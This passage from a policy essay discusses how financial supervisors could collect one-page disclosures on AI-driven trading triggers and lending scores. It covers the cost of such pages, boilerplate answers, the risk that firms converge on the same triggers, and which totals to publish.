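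But a firm can complete the list without disclosing its most valuable secrets. Larkfield's page contains no forecasts, planned share purchases or instructions to its model. The sensitive parts are the triggers and the sizes of the sales. A supervisor could keep these in a separate file that only a few staff can open, and delete old versions once they are no longer useful.

With encrypted totals, which Kohli proposes for orders, the supervisor in this example would learn that ten firms would sell €2.8 billion on Wednesday, but not that a vendor's risk score linked three of them to the volatility index. She could use encrypted totals for frequent monitoring and ask for the triggers only when a total was worryingly large.

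### Cost

Large banks are already building much of what they would need. In its response to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase listed the controls it has identified for AI agents, including traceable actions, limits on what agents may do, points at which riskier actions go to a human, and ways for people to override an agent. A bank with these controls would have the records to fill in most of the page. The main new expense would be running the common scenario through systems that different departments own.

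For a small manager, even one page could be a burden, and exempting small firms would fit the FSB's emphasis on proportionality. But small firms with the same overlay could together sell a large amount. If 500 exempt firms would each sell €5 million at the same level, they would sell €2.5 billion in total, nearly as much as the five large firms. It would be easier for supervisors to ask the vendor of the risk score how many clients use it, how much money they manage and what they usually do when it turns red. One vendor's answer could replace hundreds of forms, though a vendor outside the financial sector may not have to reply.

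### Boilerplate

Firms often respond to disclosure rules with vague text that their lawyers consider safe. For example, the advisers' brochures that Meng and Chen studied often left it unclear whether an adviser used AI in investing. Formal certificates can be just as uninformative. The SEC found that the certificate Knight Capital's chief executive signed in 2012 referred to the firm's processes for complying with the market access rule but did not confirm that its controls complied.

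Asking for numbers and evidence makes it harder for a firm to be vague. A firm can write "robust human oversight" without checking anything, but to report the results of two drills it must hold them or lie. MSP Advisory, a consultancy, urged the FSB to judge documentation by whether a third party could examine it. It also warned against accepting a model's written reasoning as proof of how the model reached its output. Ren and colleagues similarly rank an agent's own account as the weakest evidence, below a firm's internal records, tests that repeat the decision, and confirmation from outside sources such as an exchange.

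Examples would help honest firms that don't know what a good answer looks like. In October 2026 the FCA, the UK's conduct regulator, published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and work with firms. Regulators could publish similar examples for these pages, using invented firms.

Supervisors can also check firms' answers against what happens later. Suppose Larkfield reported that it would sell nothing with the volatility index at 35, but when the index reached 35, transaction reports from its brokers showed that it sold €600 million that day. The firm would have to explain the difference, and would probably prepare next year's page more carefully. These checks would be rare, because markets are seldom that turbulent, but the possibility of one gives firms a reason to run the scenario properly.

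### Whether a template would make firms more alike

A common form could make firms more likely to sell at the same time, which is the risk it is meant to detect. Suppose five firms have systems that start selling when the volatility index reaches 26, 28, 30, 34 and 38, and the supervisor's scenario always peaks at 31. The first three firms would have to report large sales. To avoid questions from the supervisor, all three might raise their triggers to 32. They would then report no triggered sales in the scenario, but if the index actually reached 32, they would all sell at once instead of at different times.

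In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gave a similar reason for not publishing full details of the models the Fed used to stress-test banks. If banks simply copied those models, he said, they might all share the same blind spots. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the details, partly because banks had complained that the tests were opaque.

The form should therefore standardise the questions without suggesting right answers. Supervisors could change the scenario each time, keep it secret until firms had submitted their triggers, and ask for sales at several levels, such as 25, 30, 35 and 40. Above all, they should avoid a pass mark for individual firms, because whether Larkfield's €600 million is too high or too low depends on who else would be selling.

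Supervisors could still cause convergence informally. If an examiner praises one firm's overlay, competitors will hear about it from consultants within months. This risk is hard to remove, but supervisors could at least see from the combined pages whether triggers were converging from year to year.

### What should be public

Most of the page should go only to supervisors. Publishing individual triggers would invite other traders to exploit them, and publishing override rates might encourage firms to reject a few harmless proposals each week for appearances.

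Supervisors should make some totals public, because a firm can't otherwise allow for how many others might act the same way. They could publish the value of assets under automatic selling rules, the market shares of the main model and data providers, and roughly how much all firms together would sell in scenarios of different severity. A risk manager at Larkfield who read that such sales could reach a third of a normal day's trading might decide to sell more slowly or keep more cash. Others might plan to sell earlier, so supervisors should round the figures, delay publication by a few months, and leave out the exact level at which selling begins.

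When few firms take part, a published total can reveal confidential information. If the supervisor published Wednesday's €2.8 billion, each of the ten firms could subtract its own sales and learn the other nine's combined sales. She could wait until enough firms took part, or publish only a range.

This would go further than most authorities do now. In the FSB's 2025 survey, just over half of the supervisors who collect data on AI publish any combined findings.

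The public has a stronger claim to information about lending than about trading. Applicants can't exploit a lender's overall refusal rate the way a hedge fund can exploit a trading trigger, and they benefit from knowing that several local banks use the same score. Quarterly figures on approvals, refusals and cuts to credit limits, by type of borrower, would also help central banks and governments see a credit squeeze in time to act. Lenders should keep their exact cut-offs confidential, because borrowers could otherwise adjust their applications to just meet them.
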